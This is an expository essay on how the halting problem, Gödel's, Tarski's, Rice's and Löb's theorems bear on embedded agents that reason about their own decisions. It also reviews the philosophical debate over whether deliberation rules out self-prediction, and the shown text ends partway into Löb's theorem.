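# Limits of logical reasoning for agents that reason about their own decisions

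## Programs, proofs and agents inside their own world

In the 1930s Kurt Gödel, Alonzo Church, Alan Turing and Alfred Tarski proved that some kinds of question have no general mechanical method of solution. No program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. No consistent formal theory with enough arithmetic can prove or disprove every arithmetical sentence, or prove its own consistency. These results from mathematical logic and the theory of computation bear on the theory of rational agents because an agent that is part of the world has to reason about programs and proofs that include its own: what it will decide, whether a successor with the same design will reason well, and what another agent will do after reading its source code. The theorems state less than people often suppose, so how far they limit such an agent depends on the exact statement of each.

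### Alexei and Emmy

Most theories of rational choice place the agent outside the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with Alexei, who is playing a video game. Alexei observes the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing. He may not know which one he is playing, but he always knows what follows from the rules of each. To choose, he compares the outputs of all the inputs open to him and picks the input with the best output. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game.

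Emmy is inside the world she acts on. Her choice is a fact about that world, and since she will take only one action, it is unclear what it means to compare it with the actions she doesn't take. She is smaller than the world, so she cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. She is made of the same kind of parts as everything else, so she can think about herself and alter herself.

Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei dualistic and agents like Emmy embedded. They describe an embedded agent as one that has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of parts similar to the environment's. These traits overlap. For example, a world much larger than the agent may contain a second copy of it, which leaves no clean boundary around "the agent's output". The best-known formal model of a dualistic agent,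 Marcus Hutter's AIXI, considers every computable environment but is itself uncomputable, so none of those environments contains anything like AIXI.

Alexei is assumed to have perfect knowledge of consequences, and the limits of logic begin to matter when we drop that assumption. Emmy has to compute what follows from what she knows, and some of what follows concerns the computation she is carrying out. To make this exact, Demski and Garrabrant replace the agent with a program A and the world with a program U that calls A, and let A search for proofs about what A and U return. "What will Emmy do?" then becomes a question about the output of a program, and there are theorems in logic about such questions. The replacement is a modelling assumption, so results about A apply to a real agent only to the extent that the assumption holds.

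### Programs, theories and proof search

Here, a program is a finite text of instructions for an idealised computer. Turing's version has finitely many internal states and an unlimited tape on which it reads or writes one symbol at a time. Because each program is a finite string, one can list them all as M₁, M₂, M₃, …, and Turing built a universal machine that runs any program on the list when given its number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* (2004) recounts that the other definitions of computation from the 1930s all proved equivalent to Turing's, and that mathematicians accept the Church–Turing thesis that these definitions capture everything a mechanical method can do. A class of yes-or-no questions is decidable if a single program halts with the right answer on every question in the class; otherwise it is undecidable.

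A formal theory consists of a language, axioms and rules of inference, where a program can recognise the axioms and check each use of a rule. A proof is a finite sequence of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, so a program can also check proofs. The standard example of a formal theory is Peano arithmetic (PA), which has axioms for successor, addition and multiplication, and an induction axiom for every formula of its language. A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction, sound if it proves only true sentences, and complete if, for every sentence, it proves either the sentence or its negation. □P abbreviates "P is provable in the theory under discussion".

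The crudest way to find a proof of P, called proof search, is to go through all strings of symbols in order of length and test whether each is a proof of P. The search eventually finds a proof if one exists, but otherwise it runs forever without ever showing that there is none. Running a program to see whether it halts has the same limitation. In a complete and consistent theory, one can search for a proof of P and a proof of not-P side by side, and the search always ends because one of them must exist. Every complete theory is therefore decidable.

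### Programs that contain their own source code

For A to search for proofs about A, the text of A has to refer to itself. This looks impossible at first, since a text that quoted itself in full would have to be longer than itself. The way round is to store part of the text once and use it twice. Take this instruction:

> Write the next phrase, then write it again in quotation marks: "Write the next phrase, then write it again in quotation marks:"

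Anyone who carries out the instruction ends up with the instruction itself. Programmers call a program that prints its own source code a quine, and Demski and Garrabrant's A and U use the same technique to refer to each other.

The general result is Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938. A corollary, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* (2020), is that for every computable function f(x, y) there is a program n that outputs f(n, y) on any input y. One can therefore write a program as though it received its own source code as an extra input, and a program that behaves this way exists.

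A related form of the theorem, due to the logician Hartley Rogers, concerns transformations of programs. Let f be any computable operation that turns each program into a program. Then some program n computes the same function as f(n). The proof is short:

1. For each program x, let b(x) be the program that, on input y, first runs x on the text of x and then, if this yields a program, runs that program on y. Producing b(x) from x is only text editing, so b is computable and always gives a result.
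2. Let k be the program that computes f(b(x)) from x, and let n be b(k).
3. On input y, n runs k on k, obtains f(b(k)), which is f(n), and runs f(n) on y. So n and f(n) always give the same output.

The theorem guarantees only that n and f(n) behave alike, and their texts may well differ. The logician Robert Soare called the theorem's proof "very short but mysterious" and suggested picturing it as a diagonal argument that fails.

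The theorem allows Emmy to have a complete and correct copy of her own source code, even though she is smaller than the world. But to know what the code returns, she still has to run it or prove something about it.

### The halting problem

Suppose there is a program H that, given any program p and input x, always stops and outputs "yes" if p halts on x and "no" if it does not. We can then use H to write a program D that takes a program p as input and runs H on the pair (p, p). D loops forever if H outputs "yes" and stops if H outputs "no". Now suppose we run D on its own text. If D halts, then H outputs "yes" on (D, D), so D loops forever. If D does not halt, then H outputs "no", so D stops. Both cases are contradictory, so H cannot exist.

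This is the standard example of a diagonal argument. A table has a row for every program and a column for every program text, and each cell records whether the row's program halts on the column's text. D reverses every entry on the diagonal, so no row of the table can be D's. The recursion theorem allows a variant in which the program can obtain its own text without being given it as input. In a version from the University of Toronto, about whether a machine accepts an input, the machine gets its own description, runs the supposed decider on it and does the opposite.

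For every candidate H there is a program D on which H fails, but D depends on H, and some other program may be right about the same D. If H always gives an answer, anyone who can run H can work out what D does on its own text, since D does the opposite of what H predicts. Undecidability is a property of classes of questions, so no single program has undecidable halting behavior on a given input. The answer in that case is either "yes" or "no", and one of two trivial programs, one printing "yes" and the other "no", gives it correctly, even if nobody knows which.

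An undecidable class can contain any number of easy questions. A program whose whole text is `return 5` obviously halts and returns 5. Other programs just as obviously never halt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a machine that stays in one state, rewriting the symbol in front of it without moving, which a decent compiler would catch. Its harder example is a machine that looks for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem and halts if it finds one. For over three centuries nobody knew whether this machine halts, until Andrew Wiles's proof of the theorem showed that it does not.

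One could write a tester that recognises `return 5` and a few thousand other patterns, prints "don't know" for everything else, and is never wrong. The University of Toronto's *The Halting Problem* also notes that a program can sometimes give the correct answer, and that the proof rules out only a program that always does. If Emmy's way of deciding is as simple as `return 5`, the halting theorem is no obstacle to her.

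### Gödel, Tarski and Rice

Incompleteness follows almost immediately from the halting theorem. Suppose a theory that proves only true halting statements could prove, for every program and input, either that the program halts or that it does not. Searching through the theory's proofs would then decide the halting problem, which is impossible. So any theory that can express these statements and proves only true ones can neither prove nor disprove some of them.

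Gödel's 1931 proof came before Turing's, and its modern form rests on a weaker assumption. The first incompleteness theorem, as J. Barkley Rosser improved it in 1936, applies to every consistent formal theory F that contains Robinson arithmetic, a weak system with seven axioms about successor, addition and multiplication. For each such F, there is a sentence in its language that F neither proves nor refutes.

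Gödel's argument uses what logicians now call the diagonal lemma. For any formula A(x) with one free variable, one can construct a sentence D for which F proves "D if and only if A holds of the code number of D". Applying this to "x is not provable in F" gives a sentence G for which F proves G ↔ ¬□G. If F proved G, it would also prove □G, because a proof is a finite object and F is strong enough to verify it. F would then also prove ¬G by the equivalence, so it would be inconsistent. If instead F proved ¬G, it would prove that a proof of G exists when there is none. Gödel ruled this out with an assumption somewhat stronger than consistency, and Rosser found another sentence for which consistency is enough.

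Each theory covered by Gödel's theorem has its own unprovable sentence. Adding G to F as an axiom gives a theory that proves G in one line but has a new unprovable sentence. The theorem therefore does not show that some truths cannot be proved in any theory, though this is a common misreading according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*. The theorem also does not apply to some respectable theories, such as the arithmetic of addition alone and Tarski's theories of the real numbers and of Euclidean geometry, which are all complete and decidable. An agent that reasoned only in one of these would escape Gödel's theorem, but it could not describe the behaviour of programs in general, because a decidable theory that proved exactly the true statements of the form "this program halts" would solve the halting problem.

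The second incompleteness theorem concerns the sentence Con(F), which states that F does not prove 0 = 1. If F is consistent and contains slightly more arithmetic than before, enough to reason about strings of symbols, then F does not prove Con(F). The first half of Gödel's argument can be formalized in F, so F proves Con(F) → G. If F also proved Con(F), it would prove G, which it does not.

F cannot prove Con(F), but a proof may exist outside F. Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of PA in 1936, using a principle of induction over infinite ordinals that PA cannot prove. The result also depends on how Con(F) defines provability. Rosser's modified definition picks out the same theorems as the ordinary one when F is consistent, yet F can prove its own "consistency" in Rosser's sense. Because PA cannot prove its own consistency, adding the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA gives a consistent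 theory, provided PA is consistent, which shows how much weaker consistency is than soundness. Löb's theorem of 1955 generalises the unprovability result to sentences other than Con(F).

Let F again be consistent, with enough arithmetic for the diagonal lemma. By Tarski's theorem, no formula Tr(x) in F's language lets F prove, for every sentence A of that language, "Tr holds of the code of A if and only if A". Otherwise the lemma would supply a liar sentence L that F proves equivalent to "Tr does not hold of the code of L", and F would be inconsistent. The theorem covers only formulas in F's own language, and a richer language can define truth for a poorer one. Provability in F, by contrast, is definable in F's own language, a difference Gödel noticed on his way to the incompleteness theorems. An agent limited to one such language cannot state in a single sentence that everything it proves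 is true.

Henry Gordon Rice's theorem, from his dissertation of 1951, returns to programs. Take any property of the function that a program computes, such as "returns 5 when run without input", and suppose that some programs have it and some lack it. Then no program decides, for every program, whether it has the property. The proof turns the halting problem into the new one. Suppose a program that never halts lacks the property, and let q be a program that has it. For any program m, build a program that first runs m on its own text, discards the result, and then behaves like q. The new program has the property exactly when m halts on its own text, so a test for the property would be a test for halting. (If programs that never halt have the property, the same argument works for its opposite.)

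Rice's theorem applies only to properties of behaviour, and it rules out only a decision procedure that works for every program. It does not cover whether a program's text contains the symbol 5, which is easy to decide, or whether a program stops within a thousand steps, which can be decided by running it for that long. The theorem does apply to the property "returns 5", but it is still easy to tell that the program `return 5` has that property.

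### Undecidable, unprovable, intractable, unpredictable

Logicians use "undecidable" both for a class of questions that no single program can answer all of and for a single sentence that a given theory neither proves nor refutes. Here it has only the first sense. The second sense concerns unprovability, which is relative to a theory. For example, G is unprovable in F but provable in F plus G.

A question is intractable for an agent if it has an answer in principle but the agent lacks the computing resources to find it. Suppose a program takes 300 binary digits as input and always halts quickly, and we want to know whether any input makes it return 10. Trying every input would settle this, but could take 2³⁰⁰ runs, which is more than 10⁹⁰. This difficulty does not come from Gödel's or Turing's theorems. Some programs of this kind have a structure that allows a shortcut, which makes the question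 tractable.

Whether an event is unpredictable depends on what information the predictor has. A program that returns whatever number the user types is very simple, but no one can predict its output without seeing the input. Alexei's uncertainty about which game he is playing also comes from missing information, and he could have it even if his reasoning had no logical limits.

### Three questions for a claimed limit

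An argument from one of these theorems to a conclusion about an agent can go wrong in several places, and three questions help to check it.

Gödel's and Tarski's theorems are about formal theories, and Turing's and Rice's are about programs, so applying one of them to an agent requires identifying the relevant theory or program. For an agent that acts only on what Peano arithmetic proves, the theory is Peano arithmetic. A person or committee has no such theory until someone specifies one whose theorems are to count as their beliefs.

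The incompleteness theorem applies only to a theory that is consistent and contains enough arithmetic. The halting theorem assumes an unlimited tape. A computer with fixed memory and no outside input has only finitely many configurations, so it must eventually halt or repeat one. An observer with enough memory could in principle watch it and see which happens, though this could take too much time and memory to be practical.

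Rice's theorem implies that no program correctly sorts all agent programs by what they return. Emmy only needs to find out what one program, herself, will return, so the theorem does not show that she can't.

If all three answers are yes for a formal model, the claim is a *theorem* about that model. If the formal object exists and the hypotheses hold only under further assumptions about the case, the claim is an *application*, and whoever makes it should list those assumptions. If the case only resembles the theorem, the claim is an *analogy*, which may be worth pursuing but proves nothing. A mismatch between the theorem's conclusion and the claim is worse than any of these, because the theorem then gives the claim no support even if its hypotheses hold. Some limits on embedded agents have nothing to do with the theorems. For example, Emmy doesn't have enough storage for a detailed model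 of her world, because the world is bigger than she is.

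## Can an agent predict its own decision?

Rice's theorem does not stop Emmy from working out what one program, herself, will return. Several writers have argued on other grounds that an agent cannot know its decision before making it, and their arguments draw on four claims that are easy to confuse:

- No program correctly predicts what every program will do.
- For every predicting program, there is some program that it fails to predict.
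- If an agent does the opposite of any prediction it hears, nobody can tell it a correct one.
- An agent that is deliberating about what to do cannot have beliefs about what it will do.

The claims about every program and about every predicting program are equivalent, because saying that no predictor always succeeds is the same as saying that each one fails in at least one case. Both are theorems of computability theory. The claim about the contrary agent is a much simpler theorem that has nothing to do with computers. The claim about deliberation is a thesis about rational belief, and philosophers disagree about it. None of the four claims implies that there is an agent whose decision nobody can predict.

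### Lloyd's uncomputability argument

Seth Lloyd (2013) argues in *A Turing test for free will* that the halting problem explains why our decisions feel open until we make them. He assumes that the laws of physics govern anyone who makes a decision, and that a Turing machine can simulate those laws. Each "decider" then corresponds to a Turing machine, and we can number the deciders 1, 2, 3, … and the decision problems likewise. On problem k, decider d outputs d(k) = 1 for yes or d(k) = 0 for no, or runs forever. Lloyd defines f(d, k) as d(k) if decider d reaches a decision on problem k, and as F, for "fail", if it doesn't. A program that computed f would predict what every decider does on every problem.

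Lloyd refers to Turing's proof to show that no program computes f, and writes out the diagonal step only for deciders with a time limit. Without the limit, the step is much like the one that uses program D to show that the halting tester H fails. If some program computed f, we could use it to write a program g that outputs 0 on input k if f(k, k) is 1 or F, and 1 if f(k, k) is 0. Since g always answers, it is one of the deciders, say number e. Then g's output on problem e must equal f(e, e), because f(e, e) is defined as the output of decider e on that problem. But we wrote g so that its output there differs from f(e, e), so no program can compute f.

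For example, if f(1, 1), f(2, 2), f(3, 3) and f(4, 4) are 1, 0, F and 1, then g outputs 0, 1, 0 and 0 on the first four problems. So g differs from each of the first four deciders on at least one problem, and the same is true for every later decider.

Lloyd's proof depends on deciders that may never decide. If a decider reaches a decision, we can find it by running the decider and waiting. When Lloyd gives the deciders a deadline and counts a missed deadline as "no", their decisions become computable. He then proves instead that any general method of prediction must sometimes take longer than the decider does.

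A decider built to defeat every prediction by simulating itself in full and then doing the opposite would never halt. The simulated copy would start its own simulation, which would start another, and so on. The original would never act, so its value under f would be F.

### From "no general method" to "this decider cannot know"

Lloyd says explicitly that uncomputability makes only some decisions unpredictable. He adds that even a predictor that is allowed to make mistakes must fail on some fraction of cases, though better and better predictors can reduce that fraction. The result is sometimes stated more strongly. According to the publisher of his talk *Theorem of Human Unpredictability*, Lloyd explains in it why "no decider is able to know what decision they will make".

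Lloyd also moves from "some" to "no decider" in the questionnaire at the end of his paper, which he offers as a test of whether someone believes they have free will. It has four questions: Am I a decider? Do I decide by a process that a computer could simulate? Can I simulate, at least partially, my own behaviour and that of other deciders? Can I predict my own decisions beforehand? According to Lloyd, anyone who answers yes to all four is lying.

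A program could answer "tea" whenever someone asks it "tea or coffee?" and otherwise run whatever program the user supplies. Such a program makes decisions by computation and can simulate any program, including itself. It can also predict its answer to "tea or coffee?" by reading the first line of its own code. The theorem still applies, because the program has no method for predicting its responses to all possible requests. But if it answers yes to the last question, whether it can predict its own decisions, that answer is false only if the question is about all of them.

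Lloyd's own example of a free choice is similar. At a restaurant in Santa Fe, he would study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, and then order the half plate of chile rellenos, as he always did. His wife knew from past lunches what he would order. He had the same evidence, and nothing in the theorem prevented him from using it. The theorem may fit his feeling that the choice was open, but he had that feeling about a decision that was easy to predict.

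We need a further premise about a particular agent to show that she cannot know a particular decision. It is enough to assume that she consults her own prediction before acting and always does the opposite, because then no prediction she makes can be correct, however she arrives at it.

*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) also formulates the claim that outside observers cannot always predict the action of an agent who is free to choose, even if they have full information about her and her situation and she doesn't choose at random. If a computer can simulate the agent, a copy of her with the same inputs will reach any decision she reaches. Her action can therefore be unpredictable only if she never decides, or if the prediction is itself one of her inputs and the predictor cannot settle what to tell her.

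### Popper and MacKay

Lloyd presents his theorem as a precise version of two older suggestions. In 1950 Karl Popper suggested that paradoxes like Gödel's can prevent a system from predicting its own future behaviour. In 1960 Donald MacKay argued that a free choice is logically indeterminate.

Popper disputed the idea that classical physics would let a predictor inside the world calculate any future event. He imagined a calculating machine that obeys classical physics and argued that it could not answer every question about its own future. One difficulty is that the machine needs data about its present state, but calculating changes that state, so its description of itself is always out of date. This is compatible with the recursion theorem, by which a program can have its complete source code, since the code stays fixed while the contents of the program's memory change at every step.

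MacKay argued that a prediction of my choice may become wrong if I believe it. Suppose a brain scientist examines me and correctly works out that I am going to choose tea. My beliefs are part of the state of my brain, so believing the prediction would change the state that the scientist examined. The scientist could try to allow for this change, but MacKay replied that the new prediction would be correct only if I believed it, so I would make no mistake in rejecting it.

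MacKay's indeterminacy arises only when the choice depends on whether the agent believes the prediction. If I choose tea because I like it and don't care what anyone predicts, the prediction that I will choose tea is correct whether or not I believe it, and I would be mistaken to reject it. We can directly study how a choice depends on such a belief.

### Announced predictions as fixed points

Let r(a) be what an agent does after hearing the prediction a. The announcement is correct if r(a) = a, and mathematicians call such an a a fixed point of r. An agent with two options, left and right, can respond in four ways:

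| Agent | Told "left" | Told "right" | Correct announcements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes left | left | left | "left" |
| Always goes right | right | right | "right" |
| Conformist | left | right | both |
| Contrarian | right | left | none |

More computing power does not help anyone tell the contrarian a correct prediction, because she has only two options and always does the opposite of what she is told she will do. But an observer can easily predict her if he keeps the prediction from her. If he is about to tell her "left", he can write "right" on a piece of paper, hide it from her, and be correct.

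An agent with three options may have no fixed point even if she isn't obviously contrary. For example, she might play paper when told "rock", scissors when told "paper", and rock when told "scissors". Of the 27 possible ways to respond to the three announcements, 8 have no fixed point.

Social scientists have the same problem with public forecasts, which can change what people do. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a separate paper, used a theorem of L. E. J. Brouwer to show that a correct public forecast is still possible. Brouwer's theorem covers many quantities at once, but a simpler argument is enough for a single quantity. Let r(p) be the share of the vote that a candidate receives after a pollster announces the share p, and suppose that r is continuous, so that small changes in the forecast have small effects. Because shares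 lie between 0 and 1, the difference r(p) − p is at least 0 when p = 0 and at most 0 when p = 1. The difference changes continuously, so it must be 0 for some p, and a forecast of that p is correct.

Suppose a high forecast makes some of the candidate's supporters stay home, so that r(p) = 0.8 − 0.4p. If the pollster announces 60%, the candidate gets 56%. If he announces 56%, she gets 57.6%. But if he announces 4/7, or about 57.1%, she gets exactly that.

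The theorem shows only that a correct forecast exists, and the pollster still has to know r to find it. Continuity is also an idealisation, because with finitely many voters the result moves in jumps. An exactly correct forecast may then not exist, although a forecast can come close if the voters don't all switch at the same point.

We can also announce a probability to a single agent. Let p be the announced probability that she goes left, and r(p) the probability with which she goes left after hearing it. If she randomises so that r(p) = 1 − p, the announcement 0.5 is correct. If she doesn't randomise, r(p) is always 0 or 1. Suppose she goes left whenever p is below 0.5 and right otherwise:

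- Told 0, she certainly goes left, so the right number was 1.
- Told 0.3, she also certainly goes left.
- Told 0.5 or anything higher, she certainly goes right, so the right number was 0.

No announced probability matches her response, so predicting probabilities instead of definite choices does not help with this agent. If r(p) instead fell linearly from 1 at p = 0.49 to 0 at p = 0.51, then 0.5 would again be a fixed point, but she would have to choose at random on hearing it. Reflective oracles, used later to help agents reason about one another, also randomise where any definite answer would be wrong.

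Economic models can lack a correct forecast too. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) continues Grunberg and Modigliani's research with a model of market exchange under uncertainty. It finds that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

The more recent paper *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* appears to contradict this. Its main result is that one can always predict social events accurately and efficiently, however the predictions influence the data. Whether this is a real contradiction depends largely on the standard of accuracy. The paper draws on outcome indistinguishability, which forecasts satisfy if a chosen family of statistical tests cannot distinguish the real outcomes from outcomes drawn at random with the forecast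 probabilities.

A forecaster can meet a weak version of this standard even with the agent who switches at 0.5. Suppose he tells her that her probability of going left is 0.49 on fifty days and 0.51 on fifty others. She goes left on fifty of the hundred days, which matches his average forecast of 0.5. His forecasts pass a test that compares only averages, but they fail a test that checks the 0.49 days separately, because she went left on all of those days.

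### The thesis that deliberation excludes prediction

Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi have argued that a deliberating agent should not assign probabilities to the acts she is choosing between, even if she has enough computing power and is not disposed to defy predictions. In Levi's phrase, deliberation crowds out prediction. Rabinowicz distinguishes two versions of this thesis in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002). The weak version rules out assigning probability 0 or 1 to any of the options, while the strong version rules out assigning them any probabilities at all. Levi applies the thesis only to the agent's own current choice, so she can still assign probabilities to her future choices, and other people can assign probabilities to her current one.

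The thesis matters for theories of choice. Richard Jeffrey's decision theory assigns a probability to every proposition, including propositions about the agent's own acts. Game theorists often assume that the players know each other and themselves to be rational. A player who can work out which act is rational would then know what she will do, contrary to the weak thesis. Rabinowicz thinks most of these theories would survive with small changes, such as having players reason only from the rationality of the other players. Levi thinks the thesis rules out Jeffrey's theory and some of its main rivals.

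### Bets on one's own act

Spohn's and Levi's main arguments start from a standard way of measuring probabilities. A bet on A with price C and stake S costs C and pays S if A happens. The bet is fair for an agent if she is as willing to buy it as to sell it. Her betting rate for A is then C/S, and this approach treats that rate as her probability for A. For example, if she considers 90 a fair price for a stake of 200, her probability for A is 0.45.

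In Rabinowicz's reconstruction, Spohn's argument runs as follows:

1. If the agent has a probability for A, it equals her betting rate, so her willingness to bet on A depends on the ratio of price to stake.
2. If A is one of the acts she is choosing between, a bet on A adds its net gain, S − C, to the value of doing A.
3. She is certain that she will do whatever has the highest expected utility.
4. So she will accept the bet exactly when the net gain makes A her best act, whatever the ratio of price to stake.
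5. So she has no betting rate for A, and therefore no probability for it.

Suppose an agent must choose between A, which is worth 6 to her, and B, which is worth 10. Someone offers her a bet on A with price 10 and stake 15. If she takes it and does A, she ends up with 6 + 5 = 11, which is more than the 10 she would get from B, so she accepts. Now suppose the price is 4 and the stake is 6. Taking the bet and doing A gives her only 6 + 2 = 8, so she refuses and does B. The ratio of price to stake is 2/3 in both cases. Her answer depends on how much the bet pays her to do A, so we can't infer from it how likely she thought A was.

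Rabinowicz objects to the premise that the agent is certain of her own rationality. If she has that certainty and can work out which act is best, she is certain what she will do, which the weak thesis rules out. Without that certainty, she might refuse a profitable bet because she isn't sure she would go on to do A.

A modified argument assumes only that the agent would probably do A after taking the bet. Offering the bet then raises the probability of A, so her response can't measure the probability that A had before. But offering her a bet today on what she will do next week can change her plans in the same way, and Levi wants her to have probabilities for next week's acts. Rabinowicz considers a repair in which the agent forgets each bet as soon as she makes it. This would protect probabilities for next week's acts but not for the act she is choosing now, since she would have no time to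 forget the bet.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, restates his own argument in reply to Rabinowicz:

1. If the agent is certain that she won't take an option, that option isn't available to her.
2. If she has probabilities for her options and uses them to calculate expected values, they equal her fair betting rates.
3. If she is choosing between a and b and prefers a, her fair betting rate for a is 1.
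4. So she is certain that she will do a, and b isn't available to her.
5. The same reasoning applies to every choice, so principles of rational choice never exclude an option that is available.
6. Principles of rational choice should sometimes exclude an available option, so she should not assign these probabilities.

The claim about the betting rate is a matter of arithmetic. Let a be worth 10 and b worth 6, and let the bet on a have a stake of 5. With the bet on offer, she has four options:

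| Option | Value if the bet costs 4 | Value if the bet costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Take the bet and do a | 11 | 10 |
| Refuse the bet and do a | 10 | 10 |
| Refuse the bet and do b | 6 | 6 |
| Take the bet and do b | 2 | 1 |

At any price below 5, her best option is to take the bet and do a. At a price of 5, the bet makes no difference if she does a. So the most she will pay is 5, the whole stake, and her betting rate is 5/5 = 1.

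Rabinowicz replies that the agent is willing to pay 5 only if doing a comes with the bet. At that price, the bet on its own can't gain her anything and could lose her 5, so any doubt about whether she will do a is a reason to refuse it. He compares her to a motorist behind a slow vehicle who is willing to swerve and accelerate, but not to accelerate if she might fail to swerve. Levi answers that taking the bet and doing a is by assumption a single option. She can bring it about just by choosing it, so she has no doubt to consider about whether she will do a. In his view, considering the bet on its own belongs to a situation in which she isn't deliberating about a.

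Levi is right about the problem with four options. But in that problem, the agent's betting rate is 1 merely because she prefers a, whatever she believed before the offer. The arithmetic is consistent with both the conclusion that she has no probability for a and the conclusion that betting rates don't measure probabilities in such cases.

Levi also claims less than critics have sometimes said. He says that his argument does not show that act probabilities are incoherent, and that a deliberating agent could have them. But they would be a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation, because she could not use them to calculate expected values. His conclusion therefore depends on a view about what probabilities are for, as well as on the premises about available options and principles of choice, and these are all theses about rationality that no theorem proves.

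### Uses for act probabilities

Rabinowicz treats probability as a measure of the strength of belief, which bets reveal in ordinary cases but not always. He also describes a betting arrangement that does not change the agent's incentives. The agent commits to one side of a bet on A without knowing whether she will be the buyer or the seller. Suppose her probability for A is 0.7 and the stake is 10. At a price of 7, buying and selling both have an expected gain of 0. At a price of 6, the expected gain is 1 for buying and −1 for selling. If she has no idea which side she will get, and judges the commitment by the worse side, she will accept only a price of 7, which reveals her probability of 0.7. Rabinowicz admits that an agent would rarely be so ignorant of which side she would get.

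Spohn has another argument that doesn't involve betting. A decision maker chooses the act she likes best, however probable it is, so there is no point in giving her probabilities for her acts. Rabinowicz replies that if she had such a probability before she began to deliberate, she has no reason to lose it just because it is useless. It may also be useful, since she can save time by not thinking hard about an unattractive option that she is unlikely to choose.

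Act probabilities can also explain why some deliberation never settles. In a well-known example, Death is very good at predicting whether a traveller will go to Damascus or Aleppo, and waits for him in the predicted city. The more likely the traveller thinks he is to go to Aleppo, the better Damascus looks, and vice versa. He is like the agent who goes left whenever the announced probability of left is below 0.5, except that he estimates the probability himself.

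The decision theorist James Joyce agrees with Spohn and Levi that "I am likely to do this, so I should do it" is always a bad argument, and he keeps an agent's probabilities for her own acts out of the calculation of expected utility. But *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price 2019) explains that he thinks she needs these probabilities to understand how her decisions cause her acts. On Joyce's account, beliefs about one's own decisions are self-fulfilling. As an act comes to look better, the agent becomes more confident that she will decide on it, and when she is certain, she has decided. She may ignore earlier evidence about what she is likely to do, because any belief she comes to hold about her decision will be evidence for its own truth.

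Like the conformist, Joyce's agent has more than one fixed point, meaning that more than one prediction would be correct if she believed it. Her preferences determine which of them she comes to believe. Joyce's position is therefore far from Lloyd's, since Joyce's agent never lacks a correct prediction.

### Gaps in belief and the question of what to do

In *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), Hájek rejects the thesis altogether. He argues that it would make gaps in our probabilities common, and that such gaps cause trouble for standard accounts of conditional probability and of learning from evidence. The gaps would also spread to other events. In one example, he is deciding whether to go on holiday to Italy or Iraq, and his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't have a probability for going to Iraq, he can't have one for his wife worrying either. In another, you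 estimate what some agent will choose and then discover that the agent is you. It would be odd if this discovery destroyed your estimate, since you have only gained information.

Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that gaps of this kind are ordinary. In their example, Miss Marple was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. Over lunch she found new evidence, which she is still thinking over. Reporting her confidence as 75% would now be misleading, and there isn't yet a new figure. Any agent that takes time to update its beliefs will have such gaps. Liu and Price acknowledge, though, that Marple has new evidence, while someone who starts to deliberate may have none.

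Liu and Price's main argument uses an idea that the philosopher Richard Moran calls transparency. If someone asks me whether I believe that it is raining, I think about the weather, not about my own mind. Similarly, if someone asks what I am going to do while I am deliberating, I think about what to do. Liu and Price imagine a guest whose landlady asks him whether he will have toast, and also whether he expects to order toast today. He can try to answer the second question as an outsider would, from what he has ordered at past breakfasts. But while he is still deciding, it amounts to the same question as the first.

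Liu and Price accept that the guest might carry a phone that predicts his breakfast from his past orders. Whether the phone's probabilities count as his depends on what we mean by "agent" and "credence". They think much of the dispute between Joyce and Levi is also about words, since Joyce classifies intentions as a kind of belief and Levi doesn't. In their view, both accept that someone deciding what to do shouldn't use evidence about what they are likely to do.

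But such evidence can bear on a decision in other ways. In *Deliberation and prediction*, Katia Vavova argues that a prediction plays a different role for someone who is deliberating than for an onlooker. She compares two people who each have a 30% chance of running a marathon. One must win a place in a lottery, and the other has kept only 30% of her past resolutions to exercise. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both. But if the second person treats her 30% chance like lottery odds, she overlooks the fact that keeping to her training is up to her. Vavova still thinks predictions have a role in deliberation. A smoker who knows how often people fail to quit, for example, has a good reason to arrange support before trying.

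A program can still store a probability for its own next act. Liu and Price describe a creature that moves left or right depending on the toss of a coin inside it. While the coin is in the air, the creature can assign 50% to each direction. Another creature tosses its own processor, so it can't calculate anything until the processor lands. In such cases, whether an agent can predict its choice while making it depends on how the agent is built.

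Emmy could therefore run a predictor alongside the routine that makes her decisions. If the routine never reads the predictor's output, the output can be correct, though whether to call it her belief is partly a question of terminology. If the routine does read the output, a correct prediction exists only if her response has a fixed point, meaning a prediction that leads her to act as predicted. A correct prediction can also lead her to a bad choice, as happens to some agents that use proofs to reason about their own actions.

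## Löb's theorem and what a reasoner can prove about itself

Suppose Emmy acts on what Peano arithmetic (PA) proves. She would like an assurance that everything PA proves is true. The reflection principle expresses this as □P → P for every sentence P, where □P means that PA proves P. In 1955 Martin Löb showed that PA proves □P → P only when it also proves P.

Löb was answering a question from the logician Leon Henkin. Gödel's sentence G is equivalent to its own unprovability in PA, and Henkin asked whether PA proves a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability. The answer isn't obvious, since both yes and no seem consistent with the definition of H.

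### The derivability conditions

Löb's proof uses three facts about how a theory T handles its own provability predicate □. Logicians call them the derivability conditions:

- **D1.** If T proves P, then T proves □P.
- **D2.** T proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q).
- **D3.** T proves □P → □□P.

Gödel's argument used D1 to get from a proof of G to a proof of □G. D2 is the fact that joining proofs of P → Q and P and adding one line gives a proof of Q. D3 requires T itself to prove D1, and showing that it does takes most of the effort. None of the three amounts to P → □P, which T does not prove in general.

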